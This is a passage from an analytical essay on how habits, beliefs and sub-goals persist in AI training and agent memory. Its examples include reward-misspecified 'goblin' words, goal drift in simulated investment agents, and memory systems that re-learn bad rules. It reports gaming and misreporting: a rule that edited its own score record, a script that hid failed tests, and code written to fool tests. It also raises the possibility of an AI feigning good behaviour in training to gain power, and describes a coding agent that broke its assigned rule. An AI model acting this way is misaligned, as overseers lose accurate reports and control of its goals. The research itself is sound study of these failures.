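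OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to its coding tool to discourage creature words.

The goblins started because the company rewarded them by mistake, and only later became a self-propagating idea. It isn't entirely clear what the mistake was. The scoring system may have given higher scores to mentions of creatures, or to playful writing, which often happened to include goblins. The investigators could test this by taking a playful answer, replacing "little goblin" with "little problem" and scoring it again. If the score stayed the same, the system was rewarding the playful writing and not the goblins.

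The recycling looks more like self-propagation, because goblins in one model's answers can lead to goblins in the next model's. But we don't know how strong this effect was. GPT-5.5's training began before anyone had found the cause, so the increase in that model might be due to recycled answers, the faulty reward, or both. If each mention in one generation of training data led to an average of 0.5 mentions in the next, the habit would shrink to an eighth of its size within three generations once the reward was gone. If each led to more than one, the habit would keep growing until somebody filtered the data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, which was sensible, but it means we can't tell whether the habit would have shrunk or grown without the filtering. Training two otherwise identical models without the reward, only one of them on filtered data, would separate the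 effect of recycling from that of the reward.

### Odd words in a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning can leave odd words there too. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in its reasoning where they made little ordinary sense.

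A worthless rule may collect credit by association. Training often gives a single score to a whole attempt, so every word in a successful attempt shares the credit, like the rules that are active when the robot gets its food. Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds in 4. A common method compares each attempt with the average, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If a word that doesn't help solve the problem appears in three of the successes and three of the failures, its total is 2.25 − 0.75 = +1.5, and training makes the word more likely.

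An idle word that has no connection with success may gain credit by luck in one batch and lose it in the next. It gains nothing on average, so its frequency only drifts up and down. To rise steadily, it needs a connection with success, such as being part of a phrase the model tends to use when it begins a good method. It can then gain credit along with the method.

The words may also serve a purpose. A word could have become shorthand with a definite meaning in the model's reasoning that we don't recognize. Or it could be useful padding, since a model does some computation for every word it writes, and extra words allow more computation before it commits to an answer. The word may also have helped at an earlier stage of training and stayed because one extra word does almost no harm.

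Researchers could test these explanations by stopping a model partway through its reasoning, changing the odd words, and letting it continue. If its answers got worse when the words were removed but not when other filler replaced them, the words were probably giving the model more time to compute. If its answers got worse with any replacement, the words probably carried meaning. If its answers stayed the same, the words had no effect by that point in training, and researchers would need to test earlier versions of the model to see whether they had ever been useful.

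### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, has proposed the behavioral selection model, a general way to predict what training will favour. In this model, an AI is a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the AI does. A pattern might be a narrow habit, such as closing every bracket in a piece of code, or a broad aim, such as getting a high reward. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to select it. To predict which patterns will do well, we work out what each would make the AI do, and then how much that behaviour would help the pattern keep its influence.

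Whether a pattern gains influence depends on exactly what training measures. Mallen considers a pattern that aims to increase the reward number in a log file. The pattern gains no influence by editing the file if training gets its reward from somewhere else, but it does gain influence if the easiest way to increase the number is to do the task well. H59 got ahead by editing a record because EURISKO used that record for its scores.

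Very different aims can lead to equally well-rewarded behaviour. An AI might want the reward itself, or it might want long-term power and behave well in training so that its developers will deploy it. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow habits that happen to suit the training tasks. If these all cause the same behaviour, selection can't favour one over another, so Mallen adds a prior, which includes habits the model picked up from human writing and any tendency of training to favour simple patterns.

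For example, suppose a coding model starts out 100 times as likely to solve a problem properly as to write code that only fools the tests. If each round of training raises the odds of fooling the tests, relative to solving the problem properly, by 5 per cent, the two will be equally likely after about 94 rounds. If training stops after 20, the model will still be about 38 times as likely to solve the problem properly. The model might also never try to fool the tests, in which case training can't reward it for doing so. Mallen thinks this is why many current models don't cheat in ways that would have earned them more reward.

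The goblins fit the basic model well, because the reward directly favoured the behaviour. Idle rules and words fit it less well. The model assumes that training correctly credits the patterns responsible for a high reward, but these hitchhikers gain influence because training credits them by mistake. To cover such cases, we would have to add errors in credit assignment to the model.

Mallen also notes that selection may continue after training. If many copies of an AI share a memory, the ideas stored there can gain or lose influence too. Mallen at first called discussion of this speculative, but later expected such cultural processes to explain much of what motivates AIs once they can work coherently for long periods.

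The main objection is that the model leaves out reflection. A capable AI may think about its own aims and rules and decide to change them, so the ones it ends up with could depend more on its own judgement than on what training rewarded. Mallen accepts this and thinks reflection might be the most important cause of an AI's motivations. But H59's score was nearly perfect, so to catch a rule like it, the AI would have to watch what the rule did, as Lenat had to.

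## How can a belief or a sub-goal keep itself from being dropped?

H59 lasted because it altered a record that EURISKO relied on. Most beliefs and sub-goals can't do that, but they still affect what a reasoner does next, which affects what evidence it sees and what work it finds to do. The script that reran failed tests survived by hiding failures, but an idea can also last without hiding anything.

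### Beliefs that prevent their own test

A learner that repeats what went well soon discovers when it has overestimated an option, because it keeps using it, but never discovers when it has underestimated one, because it stops using it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

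Suppose a reasoner tries a new search tool that saves half an hour per search on average, with a standard deviation of one hour. If the savings follow a bell curve, there is a 31 per cent chance that the first search takes longer than it would have with the old tool. A reasoner that then notes "the new tool is slower" and never uses it again loses an average of half an hour on every later search. Keeping a running average doesn't solve the problem. If the reasoner gives up the first time the average falls below zero, it has a 47 per cent chance of giving up eventually, because it could quit after any use and never tries the tool again once it has quit.

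A reasoner can avoid most of this damage by responding to a bad first search with nine more, and giving up only if the ten searches lose time on average. It then wrongly gives up about 3 per cent of the time. If the tool really wastes half an hour per search, the nine extra searches waste four and a half hours on average. A reasoner that starts out thinking the tool is as likely to save half an hour as to waste it should run the extra searches if it expects to search at least 23 more times. One that works for years should therefore retry many things it has given up on.

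A learner can underestimate something without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of an option that pays nothing on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learner's final estimate is below zero 59 per cent of the time, and its mean is −0.14. The estimate is biased downward because ten more samples shrink an early average of +1 to about 0.17, on average, while one more sample shrinks an early average of −1 only to about −0.67.

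The learner in this example calculates correctly but still ends up biased. A learner that uses Bayes' rule does better, because it allows for how few samples it has. Denrell proves that such learners are right on average, but also that when payoffs and priors follow bell curves, most of them still end up too pessimistic, balanced by a minority who are too optimistic.

The effect protects warnings more than recommendations. An AI that follows the note "use the new tool" keeps seeing how well the tool works, but an AI that follows "avoid the new tool" gets no such evidence. A mediocre recommendation can also survive if the AI never tries anything else. Suppose one method works 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, and the AI tries each once, then always uses the one with the better record. There is a 20 per cent chance that the better method fails and the worse one succeeds. The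 better method's success rate then stays at zero while the worse one's stays above zero, so the AI never returns to the better method.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) calls the false belief in such cases a decoy. A decoy is a false picture of the world that is accurate about the option the learner keeps using and in which that option is the best. The reasoner expects its method to work half the time and it does, so nothing it sees contradicts the decoy. The learner is safe only if what it already knows rules out decoys. For example, if it knew that one of the two methods works 60 per cent of the time, it would know to switch after a long run of 50 per cent. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes proofs that learners still get stuck with substantial probability even after many initial trials, and that Bayesian learners can get stuck too.

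Language models can settle on the worse of two options early and stop trying the other. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to hand arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, one right 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The model saw both helpers' records before each of 50 choices. Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to stay with one helper after a few rounds, and it was often the worse one. A standard algorithm that raises the scores of options it has tried less often mostly found the better helper. In a wider set of tasks, telling the models to explore often worked less well than choosing helpers at random.

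Training can raise average results without fixing the problem. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen models on choices of this kind until they performed about as well as standard algorithms. But the trained models were more likely than the originals to stop exploring too early and fail badly, which a developer looking only at the average would have missed.

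### Beliefs that make themselves true

Retrying is a useful test of a belief only if the result doesn't depend on that belief. Suppose a reasoner thinks a supplier's price feed is unreliable, so it waits only one second for a reply before switching to a backup. With that limit, 30 per cent of requests fail, which matches what it believed. A reasoner that expected few failures would wait ten seconds, and only 5 per cent of its requests would fail. Both beliefs would be accurate, but the first leads to more failed requests.

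Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would better predict the outcomes that result from using it. If *θ* stands for the model's settings, D(*θ*) for the outcomes that follow from using those settings, and *ℓ* for the prediction error, then *θ*\* is stable if

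*θ*\* = the *θ* that minimises E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], where *Z* comes from D(*θ*\*)

The outcomes *Z* come from using *θ*\*, and the minimisation compares how well different settings would have predicted those outcomes. Retraining a stable model on its own results therefore returns the same model. But another model could still have a lower error on the different outcomes that using it would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one version, the chance of heads is 70 per cent when the model predicts 50 per cent, and it rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point added to the prediction. If the model first predicts 70 per cent, heads comes up 74 per cent of the time. Retraining raises the prediction to 74 per cent, heads then comes up 74.8 per cent of the time, and with more retraining both soon settle at 75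 per cent, the stable point. The average squared error there is 0.1875. If the model instead predicts 83 per cent, heads comes up 77 per cent of the time, but the error falls to 0.1833. The exaggerated prediction has a lower error because it makes the coin more predictable.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about this kind of danger. In the story, people build a machine to make accurate predictions, but its predictions affect the world, and some worlds are easier to predict than others. In a reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) considers a machine that doesn't recognise itself. Its model of the world might include something called the Predict-O-Matic that makes good predictions, but the machine wouldn't connect this with its own next output.

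A belief can make itself true even in a machine like that, which might never plan to influence anything. In the coin example, retraining moves the prediction from 70 to 75 per cent simply because each round fits the latest results. It won't go on to 83 per cent unless training also rewards the model for making outcomes easier to predict. For a long-running reasoner, fitting the latest results is the more likely problem, because the same system makes the forecasts and acts on them.

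Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable point if the error measure is well behaved and small changes in the model have only small effects on the world. The price feed example breaks the second condition because a slight change of opinion can switch the time limit from ten seconds to one, so it has two stable points. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to many more situations and to ordinary learning methods. This makes it more likely that an AI's beliefs will come to agree with their consequences, but those consequences may still be bad. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) likewise questions the value of a predictor that shapes events so that no practical test can tell its predictions from the outcomes.

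Something similar has happened in finance. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts MacKenzie and Millo's study of the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell at a set price. The formula "made itself true" because it shaped how traders behaved.

Watching the price feed for longer would only confirm the reasoner's belief. To test the belief, the reasoner would have to change what it does, for instance by choosing the time limit at random for a week and comparing the failure rates.

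### Beliefs that explain away the evidence

Good evidence may not change a reasoner's mind if the reasoner already has a way to explain it away. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who co-wrote the study of witch hunts, and his colleague Johan Braeckman have argued that some belief systems come with explanations for any evidence against them. A conspiracy theorist can take missing evidence as a sign of a cover-up, and a psychoanalyst can take a patient's disagreement as resistance to the truth. Some witch-hunters treated a confession under torture as proof of guilt, and silence as a sign that the Devil was helping the suspect.

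Under Bayes' rule, confession and silence can't both be evidence that a suspect is guilty. Suppose an interrogator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a suspect is a witch, and that torture makes 90 per cent of witches and 80 per cent of innocent people confess. A confession should then raise the probability of guilt to 11 per cent, and silence should lower it to 5 per cent. Weighted by how often each occurs, these probabilities still average 10 per cent, because confessions are more common.

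A rational learner's belief shouldn't change on average when it gets new information, because if it could foresee a change, it should have made it already. This holds for any test, and Denrell uses it in his proof about Bayesian learners. A reasoner is making an error if its confidence would go up whatever the result, and it can notice this before it runs the test.

Still, explaining evidence away is often right. A student whose experiment disagrees with the law of gravity should suspect the equipment. But the explanation has to be plausible before the evidence comes in, and the reasoner has to count how often it uses that explanation.

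For example, suppose a reasoner wants to know whether a repair script works 95 per cent of the time or only half the time when the server isn't overloaded, and at first thinks these equally likely. The server is overloaded during 10 per cent of runs, and those runs always fail. In 20 runs, the script succeeds 9 times. The reasoner counts the successes but ignores all 11 failures, blaming them on the server. Each success is 1.9 times as likely if the script's rate is 95 per cent, so the reasoner ends up favouring that rate by over 300 to 1. But we would expect overload to spoil only about two of the 20 runs. If the reasoner also counted the failures, allowing for that much overload, the odds would be about 7,000 to 1 against the 95 per cent rate. If the server's log showed an overload during all 11 failures, the reasoner would be right to ignore them.

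A belief can also escape contradiction by becoming vague. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a stored rule that repeated rewriting turned into a truism.

### Sub-goals that outlive their purpose

The sub-goals and beliefs in a plan can last too long for different reasons. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials come to follow rules for their own sake, and called this the displacement of goals. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian-born pilot on Admiral Byrd's expedition to Antarctica. American officials said he couldn't become a citizen because the expedition had interrupted his five years of US residence.

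Merton partly blamed the officials' careers, which rewarded strict obedience, and their loyalty to one another. Those causes don't apply to a lone reasoner, which has no colleagues. But Merton also thought that officials obey a rule partly out of habit and forget what it was for, and this could happen in one mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Lost Purposes* similarly argues that a step is worth taking only while it still leads to the final goal, but that people often continue after it has stopped doing so. For example, students study to pass exams whether or not they will remember anything.

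A sub-goal lasts especially well if the work done for it creates more of the same work. Suppose a reasoner has to move 40 reports to a new system and then switch the old one off. To avoid disruption, it sets itself the sub-goal of keeping the old reports up to date in the meantime. Each old report soon needs a repair. People keep using and editing the repaired reports, and their edits lead to an average of 0.8 further repairs (*m* = 0.8) for every repair. The 40 original repairs therefore grow to 200 in total, and all this activity makes the old system look too busy to switch off.

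Each step in this plan looks sensible at the time, since each repair fixes a report that somebody is using. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly observes that agents drift from their goals gradually, through actions that each look reasonable. It adds that breaking a goal into sub-goals doesn't ensure that the agent will follow the plan reliably, and that a check at the end may find the problem only after much wasted effort. A better safeguard might be to record the reason for each sub-goal and let the sub-goal lapse on a set date unless the reasoner renews it. The reason is easy to lose when an agent's context is summarized. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes evidence that compressing earlier context can contribute to goal drift, and we have seen how quickly repeated summaries lose hedges and details.

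An AI can also mistake a means for an end when it learns what somebody wants. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an assistant sees Alice, who wants to be healthy, choose vegetables over ice cream. If it concludes that she values vegetables for their own sake, it might keep buying them after her doctor tells her to avoid them. The paper shows that in some environments this kind of mistake leads to very bad outcomes.

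Language models sometimes pursue things that only look like sub-goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent navigating a grid. When a locked door blocked its way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was a key but no use for it, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. When it had to choose between two paths, only one of which had a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. The agent had probably learned in training that keys are usually worth having. The useless key had never served a purpose in these runs, so the agent wasn't holding on to an old sub-goal.

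### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested more directly whether language models return to their main goal after pursuing another. The models ran an investment fund in a simulated stock market. Their main goal was to hold companies with low carbon emissions, but they first had to maximise profit for a while as a step towards that goal. They then had ten quarters to switch back. The researchers scored how far the models drifted from the main goal, from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift), with separate measures for buying the wrong shares and failing to sell old ones.

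All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though it sometimes kept a few old ones. The models were generally worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones.

In a different version, the models had one goal throughout, either maximising profit or cutting emissions, while emails and news stories urged them towards the other. With a simple statement of the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Firmly telling the models to pursue only their assigned goal reduced drift in every case. This instruction was much less effective when the models had to switch back from a temporary goal.

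To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a message of the same length that repeated one meaningless item. The models mostly drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main problem. When they instead replaced the models' own past replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were imitating the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this weren't statistically significant.

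Newer models drift much less in the original test, but they can still inherit drift from another model. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift in newer models that faced 30 quarters of outside pressure. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to continue the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

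In a harder version of the experiment, GPT-4o mini followed a temporary goal for 32 quarters, then ran the fund for ten more after the goal ended. Of the models that took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a drift score of zero within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the shares left over from the old one. A sub-goal can therefore keep affecting the results after the reasoner stops pursuing it, because nobody has reversed the actions taken for it.

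Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own history. After a model had spent 15 quarters maximising profit, they rewrote its original instructions to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering was good at switching to the new goal. Models recovered from inherited drift much more easily in a simulated emergency room, where they had to sort a queue of patients, so the amount of drift clearly depends on the task.

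Agents may also drift from their instructions because of values they already have. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks and a rule to follow, and added code comments with arguments for breaking the rule. When the rule was to skip certain repeated security checks for speed, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. It was much less likely to drift when the rule was to prioritise security and the comments gave arguments for speed. The model seems to have drifted towards values it learned in training, and the comments seem to have increased the drift.

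### Do these results show self-propagation?

The experiments with inherited histories show part of this, because past behaviour in the context affected what a model did next. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found the same for ordinary working habits in *New Model, Old Habits*. They switched models partway through a series of shopping, travel-planning or web-search tasks and let the new model read the old one's history. A small model that normally typed short shopping queries wrote more detailed ones after reading a larger model's history, and the larger model checked its work less often after reading the smaller one's. The new models' success also changed, even when the researchers compared only histories with the same pattern of earlier successes and failures.

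The table shows the average percentage of later tasks completed, depending on how much of the history the new model could read.

| Change of model | Full history | Without the reasoning | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |

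Summaries reduced the transfer of habits. This helped when the history came from the weaker model but hurt when it came from the stronger one, perhaps because the summaries also removed useful information and good habits. The influence of context isn't specific to bad ideas, since even random text became more persistent when the context contained more of it.

The drift experiments are better evidence of inertia than of self-propagating sub-goals. A model is more likely to continue whatever it has done a lot of recently, so a sub-goal could last without being especially good at spreading. The researchers also chose the temporary goals themselves and usually watched for only ten steps after the switch. *The Horizon Gap* describes much longer runs, in which agents managed a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. Such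 a loop might involve a self-propagating idea, or it might come from a single mistake that the agent couldn't get past.

Researchers could distinguish inertia from self-propagation by again starting many runs from one saved state. They would add one action serving an old sub-goal to some runs, and one action serving a different sub-goal, described at the same length, to the others. If both kinds of action were repeated equally often, inertia would explain the result. If, for example, repairing an old report led to far more repairs than renaming a file led to further renaming, the difference would have to come from the sub-goal itself or from the model's existing tendency to pursue it. Repeating the test on another model would help show which.

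## Do AI agents' memories reproduce their own mistakes?

In the experiments on goal drift, a model's old behaviour stayed in its context, where the model could read it at every step. An agent that works for months can't keep its whole history in its context, so it retrieves only a small part for each new task. That part may include old mistakes.

### What an agent stores and how it finds it

Researchers mostly study this with agents, which are language models that act step by step in an environment and see the result of each action. An agent's memory can hold records of past attempts, each listing the task, the agent's actions and the outcome. It can also hold abstractions, which are rules, summaries or skills that the agent infers from those records. For example, "I took the apple from the fridge, heated it in the microwave and succeeded" is a record, while "look for food in the fridge first"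 is an abstraction. Abstractions are shorter and apply to more tasks, but to write one the agent has to guess which details mattered.

To find relevant entries, a second model turns each task description into a long list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar lists. When a new task arrives, the software adds the few entries with the closest lists to the agent's context. Because this search compares only task descriptions, a failed attempt at a nearly identical task will rank above a successful attempt at a slightly different one, unless the system also checks how each attempt ended.

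### Agents copy what they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. The researchers call this experience-following, and it helps only if the old output was good.

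They then compared several rules for adding new records to memory. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent adds | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

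Storing everything gave the worst result for all three agents. The strictest rule worked best, but it relies on known answers, which an agent doing real work wouldn't have. Using a language model's approval instead gave mixed results, and the driving agent did worse with it than if it had stored nothing.

To test whether stored mistakes caused the losses, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same records but replaced the old outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. When the agent stored every attempt, or every attempt a language model approved, the gap between its performance with corrected and uncorrected records widened over time. Only the outputs in the records had changed, so this is good evidence that stored errors led to later errors. Under the strictest storage rule the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with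 its own imperfect records than with the corrected ones.

### Mistakes still in view

Models can also repeat errors from earlier in the same task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then had them add a given word's number to a running total at every turn. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. They scored each turn only on whether the model added the right number to its previous total, so an old error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors rose.

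The researchers call this self-conditioning. Larger models performed better with a long history if it was correct, but they were still vulnerable to errors in it. A likely reason is that developers first train language models to predict how a text continues, and a text full of errors probably continues with more of them. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed attempts by more realistic agents. They estimated that something similar had happened in 48 per cent of failures on household tasks and 33 per cent on shopping tasks, though they had to judge this by hand.

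Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier total was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Hiding all but the last few turns helped other models, while telling models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results. The difficulty of each step seems to matter too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter, which only had to go up by one each turn, stayed accurate under conditions where this running total failed.

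But reasoning doesn't always protect a model. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question again after showing them wrong answers they had supposedly given. Accuracy on spatial puzzles fell by an average of 37 per cent across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell even for Gemini, which could reason before answering. The models had more reason to consult these earlier answers, which were to the same question, than the earlier totals in the adding task, which gave no information about the next word's number. An agent that retrieves records of similar tasks is closer to the situation in *Pigeonholing* than to the adding task.

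The copying grew stronger with repetition. Nam and colleagues planted randomly chosen wrong answers to hard science questions with four options. When Gemma-2-9B answered wrongly, it gave the planted answer 70 per cent of the time after two repetitions, 90 per cent after five and 99 per cent after ten. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent.

Correct answers spread the same way. After seeing the same correct program five times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote identical programs in all 50 attempts at three of five coding problems. Before that, it had written 3 to 27 different programs for each of those problems. Training small models on histories with planted errors made them much better at ignoring such errors, but it didn't reliably help them correct their own failed attempts.

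### From an old rule to a new one

A mistake can also return after someone has deleted it. Suppose a household agent has stored the useless rule "search the cabinets before using the microwave". It follows the rule on ten tasks and completes eight. An administrator then deletes the rule. When the agent next looks for what its successful attempts had in common, it finds that they all began with searching the cabinets, and it writes the rule again. Learning only from successes wouldn't prevent this, because these attempts succeeded.

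Wang and colleagues call this loop "error reproduction". A stored rule shapes the agent's actions, the actions go into a record, and the agent infers the same mistake from the record. The billing reasoner did this when it rewrote its rule about reruns from logs produced by following that rule. Something similar can happen between agents. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that belief in false claims barely declined after the agents promoting them stopped, because memories and published articles remained.

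Wang and colleagues propose keeping the records but not the abstractions, a design they call Anti-Persistence. For each task, the agent retrieves up to five records. It either reads them directly or turns them into guidance, such as patterns to imitate, a plan, or a list of mistakes to avoid. A selector chooses among these options according to how well each has worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for extra calls to the model. The agent discards the guidance when the task ends. Discarding it weakens the feedback loop but doesn't eliminate it, because the guidance still affects what the agent does and therefore what gets recorded.

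They tested the design on simulated household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld), using Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. In each of ten rounds, an agent worked through 50 practice tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table shows the final results, averaged over all nine combinations of model and test.

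| What the agent keeps | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Abstractions | 49.0% |
| Records and abstractions | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence beat plain records in all nine combinations and needed the fewest model calls on average. But agents with stored abstractions also beat agents with no memory in all nine. So the abstractions in this test helped overall, though less than the records they came from.

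Other ways of storing rules made the weakest model, Llama-4-Scout, much less successful. ExpeL, an earlier method that collects rules from many tasks, cut its success rate on household chores from 29.3 to 7.2 per cent, but raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70.4 to 88.0 per cent.

Anti-Persistence also determines how its records are used, so the gap between 59.9 and 49.0 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of storage. The earlier comparison of keeping and discarding guidance comes closer to isolating it. Storing guidance cut Llama-4-Scout's success on household chores from 54.7 to 26.7 per cent, slightly worse than having no memory. On shopping tasks, it cut success from 46.3 to 34.0 per cent for Llama-4-Scout and from 54.0 to 47.3 per cent for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

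Even these losses can occur without a mistake reproducing. Guidance written for one task may be correct but not suit the next, and it takes up room in the context. Another experiment suggests that both bad advice and poor fit matter. When GPT-5.5 reviewed each new skill before Qwen3-Coder-Next could store it, success on shopping tasks rose from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent, so some of the rejected skills were probably harmful. But when the researchers added the approved skills to Anti-Persistence, success fell from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. The paper gives no estimate of uncertainty for either change.

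### Do bad rules have bad descendants?

The most direct evidence on whether agents' memories reproduce mistakes comes from Wang and colleagues, who traced stored lessons back to their parent lessons. They flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six combinations of model and task they examined, lessons with flagged parents were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference in flag rate was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on household chores.

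The researchers warn that this is an association and doesn't show that one bad lesson caused another. They also don't have the number of lessons in each group. Differences in task difficulty could produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy, and the agent succeeds on 30 per cent of the hard ones and 80 per cent of the easy ones. Suppose also that every lesson is useless and that the agent retrieves lessons only from tasks of the same difficulty. All lessons from hard tasks would get flags, including the descendants of earlier lessons, and no lessons from easy tasks would. The gap would be +1.00 even though no mistake had passed from parent to child.

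A better test would be to plant a known false rule, let the agent work with it, delete it, and measure how often the agent infers it again from the records. Runs that never contained the rule would show how often the agent invents it anyway. The experiment with deliberately wrong skills in AppWorld couldn't test this, because the researchers kept the set of skills fixed.

A causal effect wouldn't necessarily make errors grow without limit, either. Suppose a bad rule shapes the records from which three later lessons are drawn, and these lessons repeat the error 60 per cent of the time, while lessons the rule didn't influence make it 40 per cent of the time. The rule then causes an average of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 extra copies of the error. If each copy has the same effect, *m* is 0.6 and one fresh error leads to an average of 2.5 errors in total, including itself. The loop would make the error considerably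 more common.

### A score that rewards use

The skill score described earlier, success rate × ln(1 + times used), comes from a system that Wang and colleagues adapted from an early version of *AutoRefine* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). A skill that succeeds half the time over 100 uses scores 2.31. One that succeeds 90 per cent of the time scores only 1.61 after five uses, and needs about 12 uses in total to reach the same score as the first.

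The system also credits a skill with every success that follows its appearance in the prompt, so a skill can get credit for successes it did not help cause. Gemma-4-31B completes 72.7 per cent of the household chores with no memory, so a skill that did nothing could have a success rate of about 73 per cent on them, and would score 3.36 after 100 uses.

Every second round, the system deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the skills that have had at least three uses. Retrieval doesn't use the score and depends mainly on how well a skill matches the task. A high score therefore keeps a skill available without making the agent use it more often. This makes the feedback weaker than in EURISKO, where a high score also led to more use. Even so, the deletions should favour skills worded broadly enough to match many tasks.

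The adapted system averaged 46.7 per cent, slightly below the 49.0 per cent of agents that stored abstractions without it. It also found and wrote skills differently, so the score may not have caused the lower average. The result isn't evidence against careful storage in general. The current version of Qiu and colleagues' own system compares failed attempts with successful ones, then turns each lesson into a rule, a skill or a separate helper agent. Using GPT-5.6-terra, it completed 80.56 per cent of a set of travel-planning tasks, against 50.0 per cent for the best rival.

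In other systems, the score does affect retrieval. *RoMeRL* (2026) describes a common method that gives the reward for a task to every memory the agent retrieved for it:

new score = old score + *α* × (reward − old score)

Here *α* sets how fast scores change. Suppose *α* is 0.1, new memories start at 0.5, and the agent succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks whatever it reads. After 20 retrievals, a memory that does nothing will have an average score of about 0.68. The agent will then retrieve it before an equally relevant new memory that would have helped, and so give it more credit. This completes a feedback loop between credit and retrieval, which the deletion score does not.

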